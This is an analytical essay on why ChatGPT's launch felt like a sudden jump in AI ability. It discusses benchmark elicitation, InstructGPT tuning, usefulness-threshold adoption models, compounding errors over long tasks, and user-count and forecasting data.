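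Language benchmarks rely mainly on those last two categories, about 6 per cent of the total, because a program can mark the answers. One of the paper's sample requests is for a story about a bear who goes to the beach, which has no answer key. Ouyang and colleagues put the share of classification and questions at about 18 per cent because they include open questions. On either count, most requests were of a kind that the usual tests left out.

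An experiment with two other tuned models supports this explanation. FLAN and T0 are large public collections of language tasks with an instruction written for each. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection, far more than the contractors had written. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent of the time. Both models had learned to follow instructions, but their training on benchmark-style tasks transferred poorly to customers' requests, on which they did only about as well as plain GPT-3 with a good prompt.

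The comparison somewhat favours InstructGPT, which had trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts and on the preferences of the contractors who judged the results. The customers were also not typical of the public, since for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. They had also been using an earlier instruction-tuned model. People seldom sent instructions to plain GPT-3, so the contractors had to write the first batch themselves. However, when the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for plain GPT-3, InstructGPT still won by a similar margin.

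Benchmark prompts still differ from what people ask models in practice. *RealSWE* (2026) compares 718 real requests to coding assistants with 1,229 problems from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair software. Of the real requests, 88 per cent were sparse, such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," compared with 7 per cent of the benchmark problems. The other benchmark problems often listed the steps to reproduce a fault or described the computer it occurred on. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes the prompts in prominent benchmarks as highly formal, closer to standardized tests than to conversation. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) identifies six common uses of language models from surveys and usage logs, but finds suitable benchmarks for only four.

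### Expert prompts and plain requests

The other reason concerns *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting, tuning or tools. People who run benchmarks are good at it. For DROP, OpenAI's researchers put four other passages with solved questions before each test passage and ended the prompt with "Answer:". For HellaSwag, they supplied 15 solved items and checked which of the listed endings the model rated most probable, so it never had to write a reply. GPT-3 could therefore score 79 on HellaSwag without showing that it could answer a question.

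Ye and colleagues counted how often plain GPT-3 gave a usable answer with and without the word "Answer" at the end of the prompt. The prompts came from eight datasets and included no examples.

| Task | Usable answers without the word | With the word |
|---|---|---|
| Do two news sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 0% | 100% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 0% | 86% |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 33% | 100% |
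| Opinion of a laptop feature | 13% | 87% |
| Opinion of a restaurant feature | 14% | 13% |
| Is a film review favourable? (IMDB) | 95% | 94% |

The other two datasets also showed clear gains. On MRPC, GPT-3 always gave a usable answer but was right only 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Worked examples raised that to 68 per cent without any retraining. On the restaurant reviews, the final cue made no difference, but three worked examples raised the share of correct answers from 10 to 99 per cent, again without retraining. The samples were small, but chance can't account for gaps of that size.

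The number of examples in the prompt can change which model scores higher. Zheng and colleagues ran HellaSwag on the base model code-davinci-002 and its tuned descendant, text-davinci-002. The tuned model led 53 to 39 with no examples, but the base model led 73 to 66 with ten. A researcher who included examples and a newcomer who didn't could therefore try both models on the same questions and disagree about which was better. The ranking didn't reverse on the harder ARC questions, where the base model stayed 5 or 6 points ahead however many examples the prompt held.

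The following hypothetical figures show how the effect could work across a range of everyday tasks. Each percentage is the chance of a good answer on the first attempt.

| Hypothetical model | Expert prompt | Plain request | Share of ability that a plain request brings out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Same model after tuning | 68% | 60% | 0.88 |
| Stronger base model, untuned | 85% | 24% | 0.28 |

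In this example, tuning would lower the first model's score by two points on a benchmark run with expert prompts. But a newcomer who types ten plain requests would get six good answers instead of two, and would see a large improvement. The stronger base model, the result of better pretraining, would gain 15 points on the benchmark, but the newcomer would get only about one more good answer in every 25 requests, which few people would notice.

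In OpenAI's own comparison, InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85 to 71 per cent after an hour's work on GPT-3's prompt, where 50 would be a tie. By this rough measure, better prompting closed less than half of the gap. That probably understates what an expert could have got out of GPT-3, because one fixed prompt for every request may be a weak substitute for a prompt written for each task.

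### Whether preference is evidence of ability

These preferences may not reflect ability, because the contractors may have liked an answer for its length, politeness or confident layout. The same effect appears in later blind votes between chatbots. OpenAI had also trained InstructGPT to win this kind of vote. The contractors had to guess what a stranger had wanted, and they agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgement for most comparisons.

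InstructGPT became prone to hedging because OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed possible factors. GPT-3 answered that pumpkins are strong magnets. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. A contractor might well prefer such answers to GPT-3's, but they don't show much understanding.

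To check whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the contractors who produced its training data, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced none of it. The second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The first group's particular tastes are therefore an unlikely explanation, though the preference could still reflect a liking for polish that most people share. The drop in invented content is harder to attribute to taste, because contractors had to judge whether the answer added anything to the source. InstructGPT also scored higher on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. With six worked examples, GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25 per cent of the time and InstructGPT 69 per cent. The size of that gain depended heavily on the prompt. When the instructions also told the models to decline unless completely certain, the figures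 were 24 and 32 per cent.

The more basic reply is that carrying out a request is part of ability. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for, and it responded with four multiple-choice options and picked none. On repeated attempts, it answered about half the time. It makes sense to call GPT-3 equal to a model that answers nearly every time only if someone discards the failures. Zheng and colleagues score only written-out answers, which penalizes base models, partly because they consider instruction following an important capability.

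Both sides have a point, and they are measuring different things. The best possible prompts are the right test of how much a model has learned, but its responses to plain requests are more relevant to why the public was impressed, because most people only ever made plain requests.

### Does tuning add abilities or bring them out?

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes training GPT-3 to follow instructions as a way to "unlock" capabilities that the model already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. OpenAI reasoned that the tuning was too small to teach the model much, an argument others later made about code-davinci-002 and ChatGPT. A stronger version became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that tuning teaches it which format to use with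 people. As *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out, the hypothesis uses vague terms, and critics have challenged it by showing that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of tuning.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer a sharper test. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour more frequent that the model could already produce within a practical number of attempts. It creates one if it brings new behaviour within reach. They show why reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting tends to do the former. For such training the ideal result is

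new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a good answer starts at 2 per cent and its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by 5β. Its odds grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and its probability rises to 75 per cent. An answer that starts at one in a million gets the same boost and ends at about one in 7,000, so a user will still never see it. InstructGPT's training had a penalty of this form, and Li and Liu place many kinds of instruction following under elicitation.

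The best-known experimental support comes from models trained on mathematics and programming, where a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with their base models on the same problems, allowing up to hundreds of attempts at each. The trained models solved clearly more problems on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval for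 OpenAI's models of 2022. Yue and colleagues did find that a model could gain new reasoning by training on the answers of a stronger one.

In other work, reinforcement learning went further. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used it to train models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and with arrangements of steps that had not occurred in training. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning can teach new combinations of skills depends on the base model. In Qu's experiments with three small models, it could fail even when the model had mastered each skill, because the model never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest number of demonstrations was enough for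 reinforcement learning to start working, and large gains followed. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) adds that a basic skill missing after pretraining is hard to teach later without training at roughly the original scale.

Most of the change in InstructGPT is better described as elicitation of abilities GPT-3 already had. The tuning was brief, a penalty kept the model close to its starting point, and GPT-3 could often do the task when prompted well or given more than one try. The case is weaker for truthfulness, where GPT-3 remained far behind InstructGPT even with worked examples. Today's reasoning models go through much longer reinforcement learning, so this conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to them.

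### Why tuning cannot explain the date

If instruction tuning was what impressed people about ChatGPT, the excitement should have started earlier. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API on 27 January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, and customers could try earlier versions from January 2021. The news also reached general readers through Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), which relayed Leike's example of asking for an explanation of the Moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity and the Big Bang, while InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

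OpenAI noted that the InstructGPT models it sold used a slightly different training method from those in the experiment. Full reinforcement learning reached GPT-3.5 customers only with text-davinci-003, released in the week of ChatGPT's launch. In the experiment, InstructGPT, which had that stage of training, beat the version trained only on demonstrations 73 per cent of the time, so customers may have had a weaker form of tuning for most of 2022. Even so, the stronger form alone did not set off the excitement about ChatGPT, since text-davinci-003 had it too, but without the dialogue data or free chat page.

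## How a smooth gain can cross a threshold of usefulness

One explanation for why ChatGPT caused a public stir and text-davinci-003 did not is that people respond to whether a model is worth using, which depends on both its ability and how easy it is to use. A small change in either can change whether people decide to use a model, while a much larger gain in ability may not.

### The decision to use a model

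Suppose a model gets a certain task right with probability p. A right answer saves the user v minutes and a wrong one wastes l minutes. Writing the prompt and checking the answer takes c minutes either way. The average gain from trying the model is then

pv − (1 − p)l − c

and using it pays when this is above zero, which is the same as

p > (c + l)/(v + l)

The right-hand side is the *usefulness threshold*, the success rate above which using the model is worth a person's effort and risk. If v and l are both 10 minutes, the threshold is 0.75 when prompting and checking take 5 minutes, and 0.55 when they take 1 minute.

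| Success rate | Average gain if c is 5 minutes | Average gain if c is 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −2 minutes | +2 minutes |
| 0.80 | +1 minute | +5 minutes |
| 0.95 | +4 minutes | +8 minutes |

A model with a success rate of 0.65 goes from wasting time to saving it when c falls from 5 minutes to 1, though its benchmark score would stay the same.

The reverse happens when the success rate rises from 0.80 to 0.95. A benchmark would show a gain of 15 points, and the user would save three more minutes per task. But 0.80 was already above both thresholds, so the gain doesn't change who delegates the task.

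The gain may still change whether users check the answer. Suppose checking takes 4 of the 5 minutes, and an error the user fails to catch wastes 40 minutes instead of 10. At a success rate of 0.80, a user who checks saves 1 minute on average, and one who doesn't loses 1 minute. At 0.95, checking saves 4 minutes and not checking saves 6.5. People who already use a model may therefore start to supervise it less, which wouldn't show up in a count of users.

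*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyzes a fuller version of this choice, in which a worker decides both how much work to hand to AI and how hard to check it. For a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share delegated, so the best share is almost always none or all. A tiny improvement in the AI can therefore switch the worker's choice from one extreme to the other.

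Their model also accounts for human error, which the simple formula leaves out. In their illustrative example, the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent. Success is worth 8 units to the worker and failure is worth minus 6. The worker is still better off handing over the task without checking the result if doing it by hand would take more than 1.4 units of effort.

The quantities in the formula can also change together. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) uses a similar calculation for each task and points out that a more reliable system may need less oversight. In that case c falls as p rises, and the user gains from both changes.

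Someone who asks for a limerick about their cat for fun loses almost nothing if it comes out badly. With l at zero, the threshold simplifies to c/v. If a good limerick is worth 10 minutes of effort, the threshold is 0.5 when c is 5 minutes and 0.1 when c is 1 minute. Convenience therefore matters even more for play than for work, and a fairly unreliable model can be well worth playing with.

This assumes that users know p, which they usually don't. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model to a bridge whose planks are safe over short spans and dangerous over long ones. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing spends 80 per cent of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. A person who can tolerate only 6 metres is right to stay off, even though the 5-metre average looks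 safe. If they can see where the long spans are, they can use the short ones at once. Similarly, learning which requests a model handles well can make it worth using even if the model hasn't improved.

### Tasks of many steps

Small gains matter more when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability qⁿ. A 20-step task succeeds 36 per cent of the time when each step is 95 per cent reliable, and 82 per cent of the time when each step is 99 per cent reliable. A four-point gain in the reliability of each step therefore raises the success rate of the whole task past both thresholds above.

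In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps a model can complete before its chance of success falls to a given level s. The number of steps is ln(s)/ln(q), and the last column below shows it for s = 50 per cent.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | below 0.01% | 7 |
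| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, though the same gain on a benchmark of short questions looks like the last bit of progress.

Real models don't follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, told them which words to look up, and had them keep a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without writing out their reasoning, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant 99 per cent accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models grew less accurate over the task, partly because seeing their own earlier errors made them more likely to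 err again. The researchers confirmed this by planting wrong answers in the history. Reasoning models did not show this effect, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps.

Other tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, also found that errors were not independent. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model solved 76 per cent of short tasks and 22 per cent of tasks about four times as long. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 33 per cent of the longer tasks. The paper suggests that an agent tends to persist with an early mistake.

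Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler rule for METR's data on time horizons, in which a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. The task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time would then be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon, and the length for 99 per cent about a seventieth. A model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of less than a minute.

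Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on, according to a quotation in Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). Zhao shows that METR's curves aren't enough to establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful null model but not an established law. The table above therefore illustrates how steeply success can rise with small gains, but it is unreliable for exact forecasts.

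Having AI do more steps in a row can also reduce the amount of checking. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who finds data, analyzes it and drafts a report. If AI does only the drafting, the data scientist has to check the draft. If AI does all three steps, the data scientist still checks only the report, though it is more likely to be wrong. Small improvements in AI may change little until it is reliable enough to make the longer chain worthwhile, at which point people hand over several steps at once.

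The way errors compound over long tasks is probably less important for ChatGPT's launch, because a person in a chat can read each reply and step in when something goes wrong. It matters more for the coding agents that came later.

### From many decisions to a public jump

The public does not notice when a model's success rate passes one person's threshold. The number of users at any time depends on how many people have thresholds below that rate, so whether the public response is gradual or sudden depends on how those thresholds are distributed.

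If the thresholds of 100 people are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a rise in p from 0.60 to 0.65 adds five users. Each further gain of the same size adds five more, so adoption is gradual. But if 80 of the 100 have thresholds between 0.60 and 0.65, because they do similar work and face similar costs, the same improvement adds all 80.

A fall in c for everyone at once can have the same effect, even if thresholds weren't clustered beforehand. If v and l are 10 minutes for each of 100 people and c ranges from 3 to 7 minutes, their thresholds run from 0.65 to 0.85, so a model with a success rate of 0.65 isn't worth using for any of them. If everyone's c then falls to a fifth of its original value, the thresholds drop to between 0.53 and 0.57, and the same model becomes worth using for all 100.

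This is the closest match to November 2022. The free chat page removed the bill and the need for much of the careful prompting for everybody on one day. Nobody measured either at the time, so the fit is only qualitative. ChatGPT's tuning also made good answers to plain requests more likely, so p and c probably improved together for most newcomers.

People can also save one another time by sharing prompts and showing what works. Suppose c is spread evenly between 4 and 6 minutes, and falls by 12 seconds for everyone each time another tenth of the group starts using the model. At a success rate of 0.70, using the model saves time only if c is below 4 minutes, so nobody starts. At 0.72 the limit is 4.4 minutes, and a fifth of the group starts. That lowers c by 24 seconds for everyone, which draws in another fifth, and so on until the whole group uses the model. Without the sharing, adoption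 would have stopped at 20 per cent. A two-point gain in the success rate has taken adoption from zero to 100 per cent, and an observer who saw only the adoption would greatly overestimate the gain.

Social disapproval can discourage people from using AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker whose boss can see and penalize reliance on AI. In the model, the worker ignores the AI's advice even when following it would make the work more accurate. If the penalty fades as colleagues start using AI, that is another way adoption can lead to more adoption.

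*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) predicts that adoption will generally stay near zero and then spread rapidly, instead of following a smooth S-curve. Its mathematics supports a sudden switch for one role in one organization, but not for a whole industry. Thousands of organizations with different costs would switch at different times, so total adoption could still rise smoothly.

Whether progress looks gradual or sudden also depends on what counts as adoption. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) considers medical reports made up of several tasks. Each task that AI can help with saves some money, so savings grow steadily, but AI can replace the whole report only when it can do every task alone. If a report has ten independent tasks and AI has a 50 per cent chance of being able to do each one, it could take over about one report in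 a thousand. At 90 per cent, it could take over about 35 in a hundred. The people who write the reports can therefore see a sudden change even when the savings for those who pay have grown gradually.

### Overhang, unhobbling and compute-equivalent gain

Shortly after GPT-4's release, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 321* (2023) about a "capability overhang", a gap between what a model can do and what people get from it. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what GPT-4 could do, and that people would discover it together over the coming years. He said the same had been true of GPT-3. An earlier paper he co-wrote, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), gives a reason: developers can predict a model's overall error in predicting text, but not which particular skills it will have.

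In the terms used above, an overhang is a set of tasks for which p already exceeds the threshold but people don't know it, or for which c is needlessly high. GPT-3.5 had an overhang for most of 2022. People disagree about whether overhangs have grown since. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad* guesses that the overhang has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out much of what models can easily do.

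Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the word "unhobbling" in his 2024 essay *From GPT-4 to AGI* for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. His examples include step-by-step reasoning, tools, longer inputs and RLHF, which he calls "the magic of ChatGPT". He cites METR's finding that GPT-4 scored 5 per cent on a set of agent tasks as a base model, 20 per cent as released, and nearly 40 per cent with later tuning and software. Unhobbling raises p, and can raise it a great deal. It does not fully explain ChatGPT, because InstructGPT already had RLHF.

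In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues measure such improvements by their *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing used in training to get the same benefit without the improvement. If a tuned model matches an untuned one that took five times as much computing to train, the gain is 5. Most of the improvements they reviewed had gains above 5 on at least some tests, and the tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

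InstructGPT's estimated gain depends on the test. For following instructions, as judged by people, it was more than 3,900. This estimate multiplies the gains from two steps. Training on demonstrations helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and reinforcement learning helped more than making it a further 130 times larger. The gain was above 130 on a test of truthfulness and two of summarizing, but there was none on many other language benchmarks.

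Davidson and colleagues call the figure of 3,900 overly optimistic, because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to win this kind of comparison. They also warn that a high value may only show that extra computing does little for the task in question. That seems likely here, since a larger base model still hasn't been trained to follow instructions. For both reasons, the figure doesn't mean that InstructGPT was as good as a model trained with 3,900 times the computing.

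The measure also leaves out the cost of use. A free web page that gives the same answers to the same prompts has a compute-equivalent gain of 1, which means no gain.

### Naming the threshold in advance

Thresholds are too easy to identify after a release. An observer can explain excitement by saying the release crossed one, and a lack of excitement by saying it fell short or that earlier models had already crossed it. Because v, l and c are all unmeasured, the formula can fit any outcome.

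It is hard to date when models became useful. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attributes the "ChatGPT moment" to a threshold that models crossed when they learned to follow instructions without examples, but notes that OpenAI already had a model that did this in 2021. It also describes GPT-3.5 as useful for little beyond a proof of concept, and GPT-4 as the model that was actually useful. On this account, the threshold of usefulness came either a year before the public jump or several months after it. OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement, quoted in *AI #4*, said the difference from GPT-3.5 appears when a task's complexity "reaches a sufficient threshold", but did not specify that threshold.

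Including the cost of use solves the problem of dates, though a sceptic could call this an extra variable added to rescue the theory. The best reply is that the fall in cost is documented independently of the public's excitement, since OpenAI's prices and the launch of the free page have recorded dates.

To test this account properly, researchers could first record how long people take to do a task by hand, how long they need to prompt and check a model, how much harm its mistakes cause them, and how often it succeeds (p). They could then give half of these people an easier way to use the same model. Use should rise mainly among people whose threshold falls from above p to below it, and much less among those whose threshold was already below p or stays above it. If use rose equally in all groups, or not at all, the account would be wrong or at least unimportant.

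The account would also be less plausible if, when AI had the same success rate in both, people adopted it as early for work where mistakes have serious consequences as for equally convenient work where they have minor consequences. A rush of new users after a release that improved only tasks people already delegated, with no change in price, convenience or publicity, would also count against it.

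Evidence supports some related predictions. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which work steps AI can do with Anthropic's data on what people use its models for. If people can check a chain of AI steps together instead of one by one, the steps AI does should be next to each other more often than chance would produce, and they are. Similar steps are also more likely to go to AI in workflows where it does the neighbouring steps. And people use AI for fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps are scattered through a workflow. This supports the idea that use depends on the effort surrounding a task, such as checking, as well as on AI's ability to do it. But the data are a snapshot, so they can't show whether adoption jumps when quality passes a certain level.

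Research on AI's economic value often leaves out the time people spend working with the model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. The best model of 2025 matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. The widely repeated claim that models do such work about a hundred times faster and cheaper counts only the cost of running the model. It omits the time people spend specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into their other work. Whether a success rate of 0.65 is useful depends on that time.

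The account also has a limit that better data on costs would not remove. It explains why people start using a model, but a perceived jump is a change in what they believe AI can do. Someone may be astonished by a friend's screenshot of a sonnet ChatGPT wrote, yet never use ChatGPT themselves. Crossing a usefulness threshold would explain that reaction only indirectly, by explaining why the friend was using ChatGPT.

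## What usage data, surveys and forecasts recorded

People's use of AI and their beliefs about it can change independently, so each needs its own evidence. User counts show how many people tried ChatGPT and how many use it now. Forecasts and surveys show what people expected of AI, and the few that began before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 allow a comparison of expectations before and after it.

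### The first two months

The figure of a million users in five days comes from a tweet by Greg Brockman, according to a passage that Willison (2023) quotes. OpenAI could count its own accounts, so there is little reason to doubt the figure.

The more famous figure, 100 million monthly users in January 2023, came from a study by the bank UBS, not from OpenAI. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported the study, which called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history. UBS relied on data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT averaged about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level. Similarweb's own report at the time, Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, found that traffic had grown by 3.4 per cent a day over the previous month, a rate at which it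 doubles every three weeks.

Carr's report includes a disclaimer that Similarweb's figures contain estimates and extrapolations. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, explains that Similarweb uses data collected by some browser extensions. He considers a lower figure from The New York Times much more reliable because it came from two people who knew the real numbers.

| About two months after launch | Based on Similarweb's estimates | From the newspaper's two sources |
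|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million a month | More than 30 million |
| Visits a day | About 25 million | About 5 million |

Some of the difference may come from definitions. A visitor to the site is not necessarily a user, and Carr mentions that the overloaded service was showing people a notice that it was unavailable. Similarweb's visits figure also includes the last week of January, when traffic was highest. But at 3.4 per cent a day, traffic takes about seven weeks to grow fivefold, so the two figures would agree only if the newspaper's dated from before mid-December. More likely, at least one of them is badly wrong, and 30 million is the safer number to quote.

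Even if ChatGPT had only 30 million users after two months, it grew far faster than Instagram, which took nearly a year to get its first 10 million, a comparison that Picciano repeats in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*. OpenAI had counted only tens of thousands of developers on its API in November 2021, more than a year after opening it, so ChatGPT had at least 300 times as many users after two months. That ratio somewhat understates the API's reach, because one developer can build a product that many people use. Customers of copywriting tools, for example, were using GPT-3 without appearing in OpenAI's count, though only for one purpose and inside another company's product. The number of people using a general-purpose model directly still rose abruptly, and by far more than any counting error could explain.

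### Four years of weekly figures

OpenAI later began announcing how many people used ChatGPT each week. 极客公园's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article from a Chinese technology publication, collects most of these announcements. The July 2025 figure below comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, and the February 2026 figure from CTV News.

| Date | Weekly users (millions) | Average gain per month since the previous figure (millions) |
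|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 | |
| August 2024 | 200 | 11 |
| End of 2024 | 300 | 25 |
| February 2025 | 400 | 50 |
| July 2025 | 700 | 60 |
| October 2025 | 800 | 33 |
| February 2026 | 900 | 25 |
| September 2026 | 1,200 | 43 |

The gains are approximate, because OpenAI tends to announce round numbers and may have passed them some time before announcing them. On 21 October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* again gave the number as more than 1.2 billion people a week.

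Use of ChatGPT has taken years to spread, whereas opinion about AI changed within weeks of the launch. Even if UBS's estimate for January 2023 is right, ChatGPT had less than a tenth as many users then as it has today, and most of today's users started long after the launch. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academics, estimates that about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025.

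The series starts too late to show how GPT-4's release in March 2023 affected usage, and the two estimates for January differ too much to help. ChatGPT's audience may have grown little over the rest of 2023 if it had 100 million monthly users by January, but it probably grew a great deal if it had 30 million.

The weekly count can also include the same person more than once. OpenAI counts signed-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, according to a footnote in the study by Chatterji and colleagues that Radar Digital cites. Someone who has two accounts, or uses a phone and a laptop without signing in, can count as two users. OpenAI hasn't made clear when it began to include people who aren't signed in, so part of the growth in the table could come from a change in counting. CTV News reported at the end of July 2026 that OpenAI had passed a billion active users, and the company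 announced 1.2 billion a week only two months later. Either ChatGPT gained users faster than at any earlier point in the table, or the two announcements used slightly different measures.

### Price, novelty, imitation and ability

ChatGPT's launch changed the price, the interface and the tuning on the same day, and gave people something new to show their friends. Any of these can raise the number of users, so we can't tell from user counts which mattered most.

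Price looks important. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that over 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay, which leaves about eleven in twelve using it for free. Some of them would presumably pay if they had to, but these totals aren't enough to work out how many.

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users a year after its launch and has gained more ever since. Novelty alone would have produced a peak followed by a decline, so it can't explain this lasting use, though it could still explain much of the use in the first two months. The totals also don't show how many users left and were replaced. Many of the previous winter's users may have tried ChatGPT briefly and left, and the users of November 2023 may have been largely different people.

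Imitation is harder to rule out. If existing users kept drawing in others, one would expect the number of users to grow by a steady percentage each day. John Schulman remembers users drawing in others by showing off what they had got ChatGPT to write. But the same growth would occur if press coverage grew along with the audience, or if people heard about ChatGPT from friends but stayed only because it worked.

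Ability alone was not enough to cause the rush, since the API saw no similar one earlier in 2022, but it may still have been necessary. The user counts cannot show whether a free chat page running the 2020 version of GPT-3 would have kept people's interest for more than a week.

Chatterji and colleagues sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic, using an automated process designed to protect users' privacy. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations, and programming only a small share. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53 per cent of usage to more than 70 per cent. Early users were disproportionately male, but the gender gap has since narrowed greatly, and use has grown faster in lower-income countries.

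This fits the idea that convenience matters most where mistakes do little harm, although many requests for practical guidance are serious. It also limits what the growth in users can show about measured ability, because some of the clearest gains in OpenAI's models between 2022 and 2023 were in programming and mathematics, and better programming ability affects only a small part of what people use ChatGPT for.

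### A surprise that came before ChatGPT

People who follow benchmark scores had their surprise earlier. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. He asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, how well the best models would do on MMLU and MATH by June 2022. The blog Planned Obsolescence gives the results:

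| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |

The forecasters expected models to gain 13 points on MMLU and about 6 on MATH, but the models gained 24 on MMLU and 43 on MATH. The forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. The logistic scale of the composite index allows a fairer comparison, and on that scale progress was about twice the forecast on MMLU and nearly four times the forecast on MATH.

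Specialists in the field were no more accurate. Steinhardt expected less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, and his impression was that most of his colleagues expected even less.

Five months before ChatGPT's release, measured progress had already far exceeded informed expectations. Developers had access to some of that progress, since code-davinci-002 scored about the same on MMLU as the result that had beaten the forecast. The record on MATH, which was the bigger surprise, was well above the score of any model OpenAI was selling. Even its chat model of March 2023 reached only 33 per cent. The system that set the record caused far less public excitement than ChatGPT, although the size of the gap suggests that it was much better at mathematics, even if the prompts may have differed.

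After seeing these June 2022 results, Steinhardt made new forecasts for scores in July 2023. This time the outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Both are close to the middle, so the scores were roughly what he expected once he had taken the 2022 results into account. The forecast year included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU.

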